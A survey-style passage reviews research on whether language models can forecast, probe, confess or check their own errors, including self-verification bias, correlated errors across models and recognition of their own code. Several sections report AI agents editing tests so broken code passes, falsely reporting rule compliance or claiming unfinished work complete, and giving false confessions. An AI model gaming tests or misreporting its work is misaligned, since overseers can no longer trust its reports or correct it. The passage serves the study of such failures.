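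Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small Qwen model to state its confidence at each step of tasks in text-based environments, such as a simulated household and an online shop. Training rewarded confidence that matched the eventual outcome. AUROC on recorded attempts rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Some of that gain required no insight into the attempt, since in two of the three environments a predictor given only the step number and the length of the output did as well or better. When Hathidara trained the model on live attempts, its confidence predicted from the first step which tasks it would fail, but was less able to distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

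### Reading errors from inside the model

Besides asking a model for a number, one can get a warning from a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's activations), like those of Ashuach and colleagues. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) describes an elaborate version called Gnosis, which adds about 5 million parameters to a model and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

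As the model writes an answer, Gnosis collects its hidden states, which are the final-layer activations for every token, and its attention patterns, which record how much the processing of each token draws on each earlier token. Gnosis compresses both to a fixed size, so checking a long answer takes no more computation than checking a short one. Two small networks then summarise the hidden states and the attention patterns separately, and a final component combines the summaries into a probability that the answer is correct.

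To train it, Ghasemabadi and Niu had each model answer about 14,000 mathematics problems twice and 40,000 trivia questions once, and marked the answers automatically against known solutions. They compared Gnosis with outside judges that read the text of the answer, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time. For two of the models, the AUROCs were:

| Model that answered | Subject | Gnosis | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
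|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | Competition mathematics | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | Trivia | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | Academic questions | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Competition mathematics | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Trivia | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Academic questions | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Gnosis beat a far larger judge on all three subjects for the Qwen model, but on only one for gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open model. It took about 25 milliseconds to score a mathematics answer of up to 24,000 tokens, while a judge with 8 billion parameters took almost 2.5 seconds. On mathematics and trivia, it came close to its full accuracy when given only 40% of the answer, so a developer could use it to abandon a bad attempt early.

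Most of what Gnosis detects does not seem specific to one model. A version trained on the smallest Qwen3 model reached an AUROC of 0.93 when judging the mathematics answers of a larger model in the same family, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on that larger model. Gnosis transferred less well between models that write in different styles, and Ghasemabadi and Niu do not expect it to work on unrelated models.

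They did not test Gnosis on code, where similar methods have a serious weakness. A probe can raise its AUROC over many problems by recognising which problems are hard, even if it can't tell a good program from a bad one. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested for this by also comparing only programs written for the same problem. A probe on Qwen3-Coder reached an AUROC of 0.89 over all programs but only 0.55 within a problem. Another probe, which read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, also scored 0.89 over all programs. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) likewise found that a probe could partly predict success from the prompt alone, even after allowing for the prompt's length.

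Some results are more positive. On gpt-oss-20b, Campos and colleagues' probe reached 0.77 within a problem, though this fell to 0.61 when they trained it on one programming language and tested it on another. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states early in the reasoning added little to a forecast that already included the question's difficulty, but could still be used to distinguish between two answers to the same question.

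To audit the largest-number function, a probe would need to react to the faulty starting value itself. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate that kind of signal. They used pairs of programs that differed only in one small bug to look for a direction in the activations that separated correct programs from faulty ones. On BigCodeBench, the direction separated such pairs very accurately, but it did not help to rank the benchmark's own candidate programs. Distinguishing a program from a copy with a planted bug is apparently a different problem from recognising which of several independently written programs works.

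Predicting whether a model's code is correct may not require examining the model's internals. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), the probability that Qwen2.5-Coder assigned to its own program predicted correctness about as well as a probe did (AUROC 0.70 versus 0.68).

### Whether the model knows what a probe can read

When a probe detects an error that the model never mentions, the model may not have known about it, just as a patient may not know about an illness that a blood test reveals. The probe learned from thousands of marked answers which patterns of activation tend to accompany mistakes, and the model may have no way to make that connection.

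Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found that a model's internal states can register an error that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. They gave small open models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. Probes detected the corrupted step with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models tested, but were close to chance at predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong. When asked for their confidence, the models gave only two values, and their answers were wrong about as often at one value as at the other.

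The case for calling a signal the model's own is stronger when the model acts on it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) measured four models' confidence on 1,000 factual questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. The models tended to abstain where their confidence had been low. In one of them, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also changed the activations directly. Adding a pattern taken from high-confidence answers made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. So at least some internal confidence influences what a model does, whether or not the model reports it.

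In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for coding agents. They used everyday stories to find an activation pattern corresponding to a task going badly, and it grew stronger as an agent's failures accumulated. Weakening the pattern moderately in a Qwen model reduced cheating on the tests. Weakening it further made the agent interpret failing tests as passing, which suggests that the agent relied on the pattern to recognise failure.

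A signal that a model acts on can still be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped predict whether a model would abstain, even though it was worse than the answer's probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) concludes that high stated confidence mostly indicates that the model will stick with its answer.

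A signal that only a probe can extract is therefore information about the model, but not introspection. Although a developer who can run the probe can ignore this distinction, it matters a great deal when a model has to check its own work in words, because the information may not affect the model's verdict.

### After the attempt

After finishing its work, a model can report whether it broke a rule or took a shortcut, which forecasts and probes for correctness do not cover. But if one score covers both the work and the report, training may teach the model to conceal such behavior. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a function without changing its tests, and the agent edits a test so that the broken function passes. Admitting the edit would lower the agent's score.

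In OpenAI's 2025 "confessions" training, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes it, the model gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession, which is rewarded for honesty regardless of how well the answer did. In the example, the agent can keep any reward it got by editing the test and earn another for admitting the edit. The method had a low rate of false negatives (undetected misbehaviour).

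*Split Personality Training* raises the concern that, because the confession in this design comes from the same weights as the main answer, training for honesty could in principle make the model worse at its tasks. The paper's own method puts the honest reporter in an add-on set of weights that stays off while the main model works.

A more basic limit of honesty training is that a model can honestly report only what it has noticed. If it believes the largest-number function is correct, a sincere confession will leave out the bug, and a reward for sincerity gives it no reason to look harder. For a related method, *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models on 385 school-level factual questions, each appearing once with a correct answer and once with a false one. The user then asked whether the previous answer was true, and the model learned to admit the false ones. A capable model already knows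 most such facts, so the training teaches it to admit errors it can recognise. According to *Split Personality Training*, this carried over to admitting hidden objectives, which a model might also know it has.

Models without special training vary widely in what they admit. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports of agents that had broken a rule during realistic work tasks. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 cases, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of 10. In 9 of 20 cases, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b described what it had done but did not call it a violation. The models that broke more rules also tended to disclose their violations less often.

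When a failure is obvious, even a small model may report it. The pilot for *Truthgate* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B coding tasks with contradictory tests that no program could pass. In 36 runs, the model never hid the failure. It sometimes declared the task done, but still reported the failing test. These were toy tasks with a single obvious contradiction, and an agent under more pressure might behave differently.

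Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents, then compared the builders' final reports with records of what they had done. Nine reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion contradicted it. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The report alone doesn't show whether this was a deliberate overstatement or a sincere belief that the last edit changed nothing important.

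Admissions can also be false. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been accurate by accident, since ordinary models do sometimes invent citations. Either way, they show that a model can confess because a question prompts it to. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) discusses work by Hasan and Biswas, who recommend tying an agent's status reports to the commands it ran and the changes it made. This would expose false admissions as well as false claims of success.

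### Which failures each signal can reach

Forecasts made before the attempt can catch failures caused by known difficulties, such as an unfamiliar library. Kaddour and colleagues describe a task in which the model had to add a display setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the copy of the model making the estimate put the chance of success at 45% and identified the main risk as not knowing the exact name of a setting in the underlying browser engine. After reading the finished patch, it raised its estimate to 82% because the logic looked sound, but the patch failed. A developer could keep the early forecast and have someone check the risk identified in it, even if the code looks convincing.

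Token probabilities and probes can detect uncertainty in the model's computation even when its text sounds confident. They should be most useful for errors that arise by chance during sampling. Confessions can reveal shortcuts the model knowingly took, such as editing a test or skipping a check, because the model already has the relevant information and needs only a reason to disclose it.

Confident errors are common and the hardest to detect. Across all the models and methods that Kaddour and colleagues tried, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or more. The error in the largest-number function is probably of this kind. The task is easy, so a forecast of success will rightly be high. If 0 is the model's habitual starting value, its probability will also be high. The model has broken no rule, so it has no violation to report. None of these signals would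 prompt anyone to test the function on negative numbers.

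## Why models accept their own wrong answers

Suppose the user opens a new conversation, pastes in the largest-number function and asks whether it is correct, without saying where it came from. This removes the bias towards work produced in the same conversation, but the model that wrote the function is still the one checking it.

### Checking medical answers afresh

Jin and colleagues tested this situation with medical images. They used five datasets and had six open models, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters each, answer questions such as whether an abnormality was present or where it was. In a fresh conversation, each model then saw the image, the question and its own answer, without being told who had given it, and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers scored these verdicts by having another language model compare the answers with reference answers. That model agreed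 with a human expert on 98 of 100 sampled answers.

The models approved 71.0% of wrong answers, and 48.5% of all verdicts were wrong, close to the error rate of coin flips. The mistakes leaned heavily toward approval. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, models approved wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected right ones.

Checking answers about medical images is unusually hard for models. In tests on samples of medical and everyday images, five models' false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 percentage points higher on the medical images.

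This happens partly because models tend to approve whatever answer they are shown. In 255 cases where Microsoft's Phi-4 had approved one answer to a question and a different answer was available, researchers asked it to judge the second answer too. It approved both in 187 cases. The two answers were "yes" and "no" in 68 of the 255 cases, and Phi-4 approved both in 63 of those, agreeing when asked separately that a finding was present and that it was absent.

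### Separating own errors from leniency

The rate at which a model approves its own wrong answers doesn't alone show whether it is especially bad at catching its own mistakes. A lenient checker approves most wrong answers, whether it or another model wrote them. Some models also write wrong answers that every checker approves. Such a model would seem especially bad at catching its own mistakes even if it judged them exactly as other models do.

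Jin and colleagues therefore had all six models judge every wrong answer that any of the six had given, which produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 answers. They then fitted a statistical model with a separate term for each influence:

log-odds of approval = checker's leniency + how convincing the author's errors are + dataset + own-error effect + adjustments for the question and the answer

The odds are the probability of approval divided by the probability of rejection, and taking their logarithm allows the influences to be added together. The own-error effect applies only when the checker is also the author. It measures what remains after accounting for how readily that checker approves wrong answers in general and how readily all checkers approve that author's wrong answers.

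Converting the own-error effect back from logarithms gives an odds ratio, where 1 would mean that authorship makes no difference. In the experiment, the ratios ran from 2.32 to 8.53. If a checker approves 60% of comparable wrong answers by other models (odds of 1.5), a ratio of 2.32 means it would approve 78% of its own wrong answers (odds of 3.48), and a ratio of 8.53 means it would approve 93%.

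| Checker | Own wrong answers approved | Own-error odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu | 67% | 2.32 |
| Phi-4 | 46% | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-VL | 56% | 3.17 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 92% | 4.36 |
| Gemma 4 | 87% | 5.38 |
| MedGemma | 77% | 8.53 |

All six ratios were clearly above 1, so every model showed own-error dependence. More lenient models did not necessarily show more of it. HuatuoGPT-Vision approved almost all of its own answers, right or wrong, while MedGemma approved fewer wrong answers but was much more lenient toward its own than toward those of other models.

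The models weren't told which answers were theirs, but they might still have favoured their own style. If that were the only reason, they should favour their own right and wrong answers equally. Jin and colleagues checked this with 1,200 answers, half of them right. The models favoured their own answers in both cases, but the preference was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger when the answer was wrong (uncertainty range 2.2 to 12.0). The difference varied a lot between models. Gemma 4's preference was 26 points stronger for wrong answers, while Phi-4's was 7 points weaker, which could easily be chance.

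So self-preference explains part of the effect, but probably not all. The rest could come from models checking an answer by solving the problem again. Any competent model may reach the right answer, but the model that gave a particular wrong answer is the one most likely to reach it again. Jin and colleagues do not claim to have established the cause, though their next experiments support this explanation.

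### Solving the problem a second time

Hiding the proposed answer from the checker rarely helped, which suggests that seeing it is not what misleads the checker. When models answered again with their wrong answer hidden, they repeated the error in 79.0% of cases. Jin and colleagues marked the new answers separately and found only 8.3% correct. Approving an answer whenever a second attempt agreed with it worked less well than asking the model whether the answer was correct, and let through about 90% of wrong answers.

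The models may have accepted wrong answers because they weren't using the images properly. When the researchers replaced each image with the most similar other image in the same dataset, the models still approved 74% of the wrong answers and 80% of the right answers they had approved before. This doesn't mean that the models ignored the images, because the replacement may sometimes have shown the same finding. Marking the relevant region of the image, or cropping the image to that region, did not clearly improve the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

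Giving models a fact that settled the question did help. In a small experiment with 40 images, five models judged answers about whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of the image, or in the top or bottom half. Without help, their verdicts were correct in 48% of attempts. When they were also given the region's coordinate along the irrelevant axis, the figure was 44%. With the coordinate along the relevant axis, it was 57%. That is still low for models that had been given the number they needed, so relevant evidence is not enough if the model fails to apply it.

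### MirageCheck

Jin and colleagues used these results to build a checking procedure called MirageCheck, in which a single model plays several roles in separate conversations. It reviews only answers that the model has already approved, such as a claim that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia.

1. The model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer. Say it now answers "collapsed lung".
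2. In the Contrast step, the model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would separate them. It might ask whether the lung markings reach the chest wall, since in a collapsed lung they stop short of it.
3. In the Measure step, the model sees the image and that question but neither answer. It records what it observes.
4. In the Bind step, the model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first. It picks the answer that the observation supports.

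The approval stands only if the model picks the original answer. The second answer helps determine what to look for but never counts as a vote. The verdict depends on the observation.

MirageCheck reduced false acceptance in all six models. The average fell from 71.0% to 44.8% in the paper's breakdown by model, though its breakdown by dataset gives 39.5%. The rate was about 59% with the best competing method, in which the model describes the visible evidence before it sees the proposed answer. Each step seems to matter, since false acceptance on a subset of one dataset was 53% with the full procedure, 72% without Contrast and 69% without Measure.

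The procedure also rejects more right answers. On the PMC-VQA dataset, it cut false acceptance from 72.5% to 40.3%, but false rejection rose from 14.8% to 31.4%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers approved and the share of wrong answers rejected, still rose from 56.4% to 64.2%. Withdrawing the same number of approvals at random lowered it to 55.3%. On the hardest dataset, MedXpert-QA, balanced accuracy stayed at about 52%, hardly better than guessing.

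MirageCheck also needs a lot of computation, about nine calls to the model per question. Taking the majority verdict of nine ordinary checks uses about as many calls, but it caught fewer wrong answers on two of the datasets. Among cases where every method gave a verdict, it approved 76% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck.

False acceptances do more damage when a system feeds them back to the model that wrote the answer. Jin and colleagues had a model answer, check its answer and answer again after seeing the check's verdict and explanation, for five rounds. With ordinary checks, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, and 88% of the answers that started out wrong were approved at least once. With MirageCheck, that share was 43% and accuracy ended at 41.3%, so the method prevented the decline but corrected hardly any answers.

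For the largest-number function, the model could similarly write a second version, find an input on which the two versions differ, and run both. If the second version starts from the first item in the list instead of from 0, the two will return different answers for a list of negative numbers. The comparison will miss the error if both versions start from 0. Jin and colleagues' results don't show how often a second version would repeat the first one's error with code or with larger models.

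### Mathematics and general questions

In text, models also gain little from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues had models check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (such as a larger Qwen3 checking a smaller one) and answers from other families. Verifier gain, the improvement in accuracy from keeping only approved answers, was smallest when models checked their own work and largest when they checked other families' work. More accurate models were more likely to approve their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families.

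Reasoning training seems to strengthen this pattern. In two generations of Qwen models, it made the models better at solving problems and at checking other families' answers, but more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that models trained this way have already checked their work by the time they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Any errors left in such an answer are ones the model has already missed at least once.

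Lu and colleagues found that models also approved another model's wrong answers more often when the two models' solutions were more alike. They measured this similarity by converting the solutions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and comparing the lists.

Own-error dependence explains only part of the gap between checking oneself and checking others. A strong model that checks other families' answers will often be checking weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to spot than its own. Jin and colleagues' statistical model adjusts for such differences between the models that wrote the answers, but Lu and colleagues' averages over each group do not.

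*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers stronger models and harder work. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 recent mathematical olympiad problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions, and judged 58% correct. *Hard2Verify* then tested how well 29 models could mark the same steps.

Weak checkers approved nearly everything. In one solution, Gemini stated a general claim but proved it for only one input, and Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, passed the step without comment. GPT-5 did far better, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on individual steps.

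When GPT-5, Gemini and Claude checked their own and each other's solutions, they were not consistently worst at catching their own errors. GPT-5 and Gemini both had the most trouble with errors in Gemini's solutions, apparently because those errors were simply harder to see. All three models caught errors most easily in the solutions of Claude, the weakest solver. On almost every problem, each model also judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had got right when writing them, so self-checks at this level are informative.

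OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got substantially better at checking work when it reasoned for longer about the steps, but taking the majority verdict of up to 16 of its quick checks brought almost no improvement. One would expect this if each check tends to repeat the same oversight.

A model can also use its judgment to choose among several attempts. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had models answer 86 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination eight times each and then pick one of their eight answers to each problem. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems but picked a right answer on only 41.9%. It achieved 36% of the possible improvement over a single attempt, which implies that a single attempt was right about 35% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved 43%. Both models' judgments therefore helped, but each model missed more than half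 of the possible improvement.

Taking the most common answer did not solve the problem of selecting a correct one. If a model's most likely answer to a problem is wrong, a vote among its attempts will tend to favour that answer. Jain's experiment doesn't show whether the models judged other models' attempts more strictly, so it is evidence that they verify their own work poorly, but not that they are worse at catching their own errors than those of other models.

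Better problem-solving alone may not close this gap. Of the two models Jain tested, the better solver left more right answers unselected. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* found that training a model to solve a task did not make it correspondingly better at verifying its answers. In *SIEVE*, Kim had six models with 2 to 31 billion parameters check their own answers to grade-school math problems, and none became more accurate.

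### Code, and a spread from 0% to 100%

Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, tested self-review on a common programming task, converting Python 2 code to Python 3. Python 2 rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so 5 divided by 2 gives 2. In Python 3 the same line gives 2.5. A model that copies the line unchanged produces code that runs without errors but returns a different result.

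The researchers asked 11 models to convert 60 short Python 2 functions, phrasing each request three ways. Twenty of the functions contained traps like the division example. Of the 660 conversions of those 20 functions, 262 changed what the function returned. In a separate call, the researchers showed each model the old code and its own conversion, without saying who wrote the conversion, and asked whether the two behaved the same. The models approved 83 of the 262 faulty conversions, or 31.7%.

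But hardly any of the models were close to this average. Six of the 11 approved none of their combined 123 faulty conversions. The other five approved 21%, 26%, 77%, 82% and 100% of theirs. Three models account for 70 of the 83 false acceptances, and without those three the overall rate would have been 7%. Someone who ran the same experiment with a different selection of models could find that self-review catches nearly all errors or that it misses most of them.

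Developers therefore need to know which model and task were tested before they can act on a general claim that "language models accept their own errors." A model's skill at a task doesn't show how well it will review its own work, so developers have to test that separately. The model with the most faulty conversions (65% of its attempts) caught all of them, while the model that approved all of its faulty conversions had made fewer (42%).

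A rate of 0% doesn't prove that a model is a good reviewer, because a model that rejected every conversion would also score 0%. Reddy and colleagues also counted a change from 2 to 2.0 as a change in behaviour. That can break a program that needs a whole number, but a reviewer might reasonably consider it harmless. Ignoring such changes lowered the share of conversions counted as faulty from 39.7% to about 27%. Because each model reviewed only its own conversions, the experiment can't separate own-error dependence from leniency.

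When explaining one approval, the model that approved all its faults correctly stated that division works differently in Python 2 and Python 3. It then concluded that the behaviour was unchanged because the new code used the same division operator. The difference it had just described made the code wrong, but it did not apply that fact to the line it was checking. Telling such a model that it often mishandles division might not help much, because it could repeat the warning and still approve the code.

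Some models make the opposite mistake when reviewing code and reject correct work. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had 12 models review code that describes computer hardware. They rarely accepted a faulty module, but the weakest reviewers rejected more than half of the correct ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that five models often judged correct software to be failing its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse. These experiments show that language models are not always lenient checkers, but they don't contradict the evidence of own-error dependence because they did not focus on models reviewing their own work.

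### Errors that different models share

If a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, another model can do the checking. This works less well the more often the second model makes the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, whose questions mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

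Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's. The marker overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The overestimate was often larger for models from the marker's own company.

Voting among models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some shared errors may come from flawed questions, which *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists among the possible reasons that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all missed the same 6 of 46 difficult science questions.

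Shared errors are common in code as well. To measure them, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared the tests that two programs both fail with the number expected by chance:

expected shared failures = (failures of program 1 × failures of program 2) / number of tests

If two programs each fail 10 of 100 tests independently, they should share about one failure. Across 12 models and 224 programming problems, programs shared far more failures than independence predicts. Programs from different models shared fewer than programs from the same model, but still more than independence predicts. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30%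 when all the programs came from one model.

The same mistake can appear in products from several companies. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write a program from a NASA specification for a hypothetical missile-defence system. They then ran a million random inputs through the 48 versions that passed an initial screening. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Most of the faulty versions had made the same geometrical mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

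Even so, combining three versions by majority vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one version that had failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of the original average. The shared mistake was harder to remove, and as many as 419 failures remained when most of the voting versions had made it.

Reddy and colleagues' code conversions follow the same pattern. Different models tended to convert the same functions wrongly (an average correlation of 0.52), and for a small group of functions, at least 8 of the 11 models failed however the researchers phrased the request. A second model that would write the same faulty division may well approve it.

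Models' errors overlap only partly, though, so a second model can still help check an answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) ran one model's answers through a second model and measured how improbable each token was under the second model. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. It worked even between models of similar size from different companies, and it is most useful for confident errors, which the answering model's own probabilities don't reveal. On trivia questions, the answering model's own uncertainty sometimes did as well or better. All the models were small and open.

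The evidence is less clear for longer documents and code. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than a review by Claude in a fresh conversation. But the two models found partly different errors, and one review by each found 56.7% of the errors in total, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as one by each, so the advantage may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models. The planted errors also weren't necessarily ones Claude tends to make, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a different model would catch Claude's habitual mistakes.

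A different checker also has to be good enough. In Jain's experiment, a stronger model from another company picked the right answer 3.5 percentage points more often than the model that wrote the answers did, while a weaker one picked it 2.3 points less often.

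## How authorship changes a model's verdict

A coding agent usually reviews its own work in the conversation where it wrote the code. Most of the experiments on own-error dependence instead used a fresh conversation and did not tell the checker who had written the answer. Authorship could still bias the verdict in a fresh conversation if the model recognised its own style. In the original conversation, the model can also tell that it wrote the code from where the code appears.

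### Whether models recognise their own code

*Style, Not Self* tested whether five models (DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5) could recognize their own short Python solutions. In the simplest task, a model was given one solution and had to answer whether it had written it. Only a third of the solutions were its own, so always answering no would be right 66.7% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by weighting the model's own code and other models' code equally, and it stayed between 49% and 58%.

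The models differed mainly in how readily they claimed code as their own. GPT-5 never did so in 1,668 attempts. On one benchmark, Gemini claimed 88% of its own solutions and 87% of other models'. Grok had the best result, on data-science problems, where it claimed 89% of its own solutions but also 72% of other models'.

Models seemed to do better when they saw two solutions to the same problem and had to pick their own. GPT-5 was right 81.9% of the time against Grok. But some models scored far below 50%, which means that they regularly claimed the other model's code. The results follow the length of the solutions:

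| Model choosing | Author of the other solution | Own solution is the longer one | Picks its own solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 81.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 53% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 33% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 6% | 30.5% |

Over all 14 pairings, the correlation between the last two columns was 0.93. In 12 of the pairings, the model picked the longer solution more than half the time. A model that writes long, well-documented code therefore appears to recognise its own work. DeepSeek, which writes tersely, attributes other models' code to itself about 70% of the time. In GPT-5's pairing with Grok, always choosing the longer solution would have been correct 97.5% of the time, more often than GPT-5 was.

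Models can also be wrong about the habits of a named model. When GPT-5.3-Codex had to pick which of two solutions was by Claude Opus 4.6 and which was by a small Gemini model, it was right only 7.8% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so it could apparently tell the two styles apart but swapped the names. Opus wrote a docstring (a description at the top of a function) in only 7 of its 257 solutions, while Claude Haiku wrote one in 98% of its solutions. GPT-5.3-Codex may have expected all Claude models to document their code.

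To find out which features the models relied on, *Style, Not Self* removed docstrings, comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a value holds), renamed the local variables and standardised the layout. The programs passed the same tests as before. GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell from 81.9% to 45.2%. Of the 12 retested results, ten ended up between 44% and 58%, and the other two reflected differences in length that remained after the clean-up.

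However, the stripped code still contained evidence about its author. A simple classifier, trained on short sequences of characters, told GPT-5's solutions from Grok's in 93.9% of pairs, down from 99.2% before the clean-up. For Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 65.4%. So some generation habits persist in the structure of the code, and a program can learn them from examples, but the models did not use them when asked which code was theirs. Most of the models were small or fast, and the solutions averaged only 7 to 20 lines, so a stronger model given more code might do better.

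St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found somewhat more ability to recognize self-written text across 21 models and four kinds of text, including summaries and code. Models also tended to claim whichever text seemed better as their own. Their accuracy was almost perfect when the other text came from a much weaker model, but below chance when it came from a stronger one. The difference in strength between the two models, measured by ratings from human voters, explained roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in accuracy. When the two were equally strong, most models still picked their own text from a pair slightly more often than chance. The researchers did not control for length, so some of this remaining ability may again reflect the preference for longer answers.

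### From recognition to preference

The idea that recognition leads to favouritism comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They reported that a model's preference for its own text increased linearly with its ability to recognise that text. When they fine-tuned models to recognise their own summaries almost perfectly, self-preference also increased.

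Differences in quality complicate this result. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model may be right to prefer its own answers every time if they are always better than those of a much weaker rival. Quality can also inflate the measure of how well models recognize their own text. St. Amand and colleagues asked models which of two texts was theirs and, separately, which was better. Models that often picked their own text on one question usually did so on the other, as expected if they judged authorship by quality.

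Training experiments give better evidence that a belief about authorship can cause a preference. St. Amand and colleagues trained three open models to claim their own text and then had them rank answers to 805 instructions. After the training closest to that task, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b moved its own answers up by an average of 0.76 places and a Qwen model by 0.45, while Llama 3.1 8B mostly moved its own answers down. When gpt-oss-20b was instead trained to claim the Qwen model's text, it moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places. A general improvement in judging style would not explain this shift toward the text it had learned to claim. But the experiment does not show that models without this training favour their own text for the same reason.

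A model that seems to prefer its own code can in fact be preferring a style. *Style, Not Self* asked models which of two solutions was better, without saying who wrote them. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while DeepSeek and Gemini chose Haiku's in about 64% of the same pairs. This was the only clear case of self-preference in the experiment, and it disappeared when the researchers stripped the code. Claude Haiku also tended to choose documented code when it had written neither solution, although the prompt told it to ignore comments and docstrings. Developers can therefore reduce this bias by stripping the code before review, with little loss of correctness.

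### When a preference for one's own answer is justified

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with known answers (mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions and short Python programs) to separate justified from unjustified self-preference. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The answers had no names attached, and each pair appeared in both orders so that position could not decide the result.

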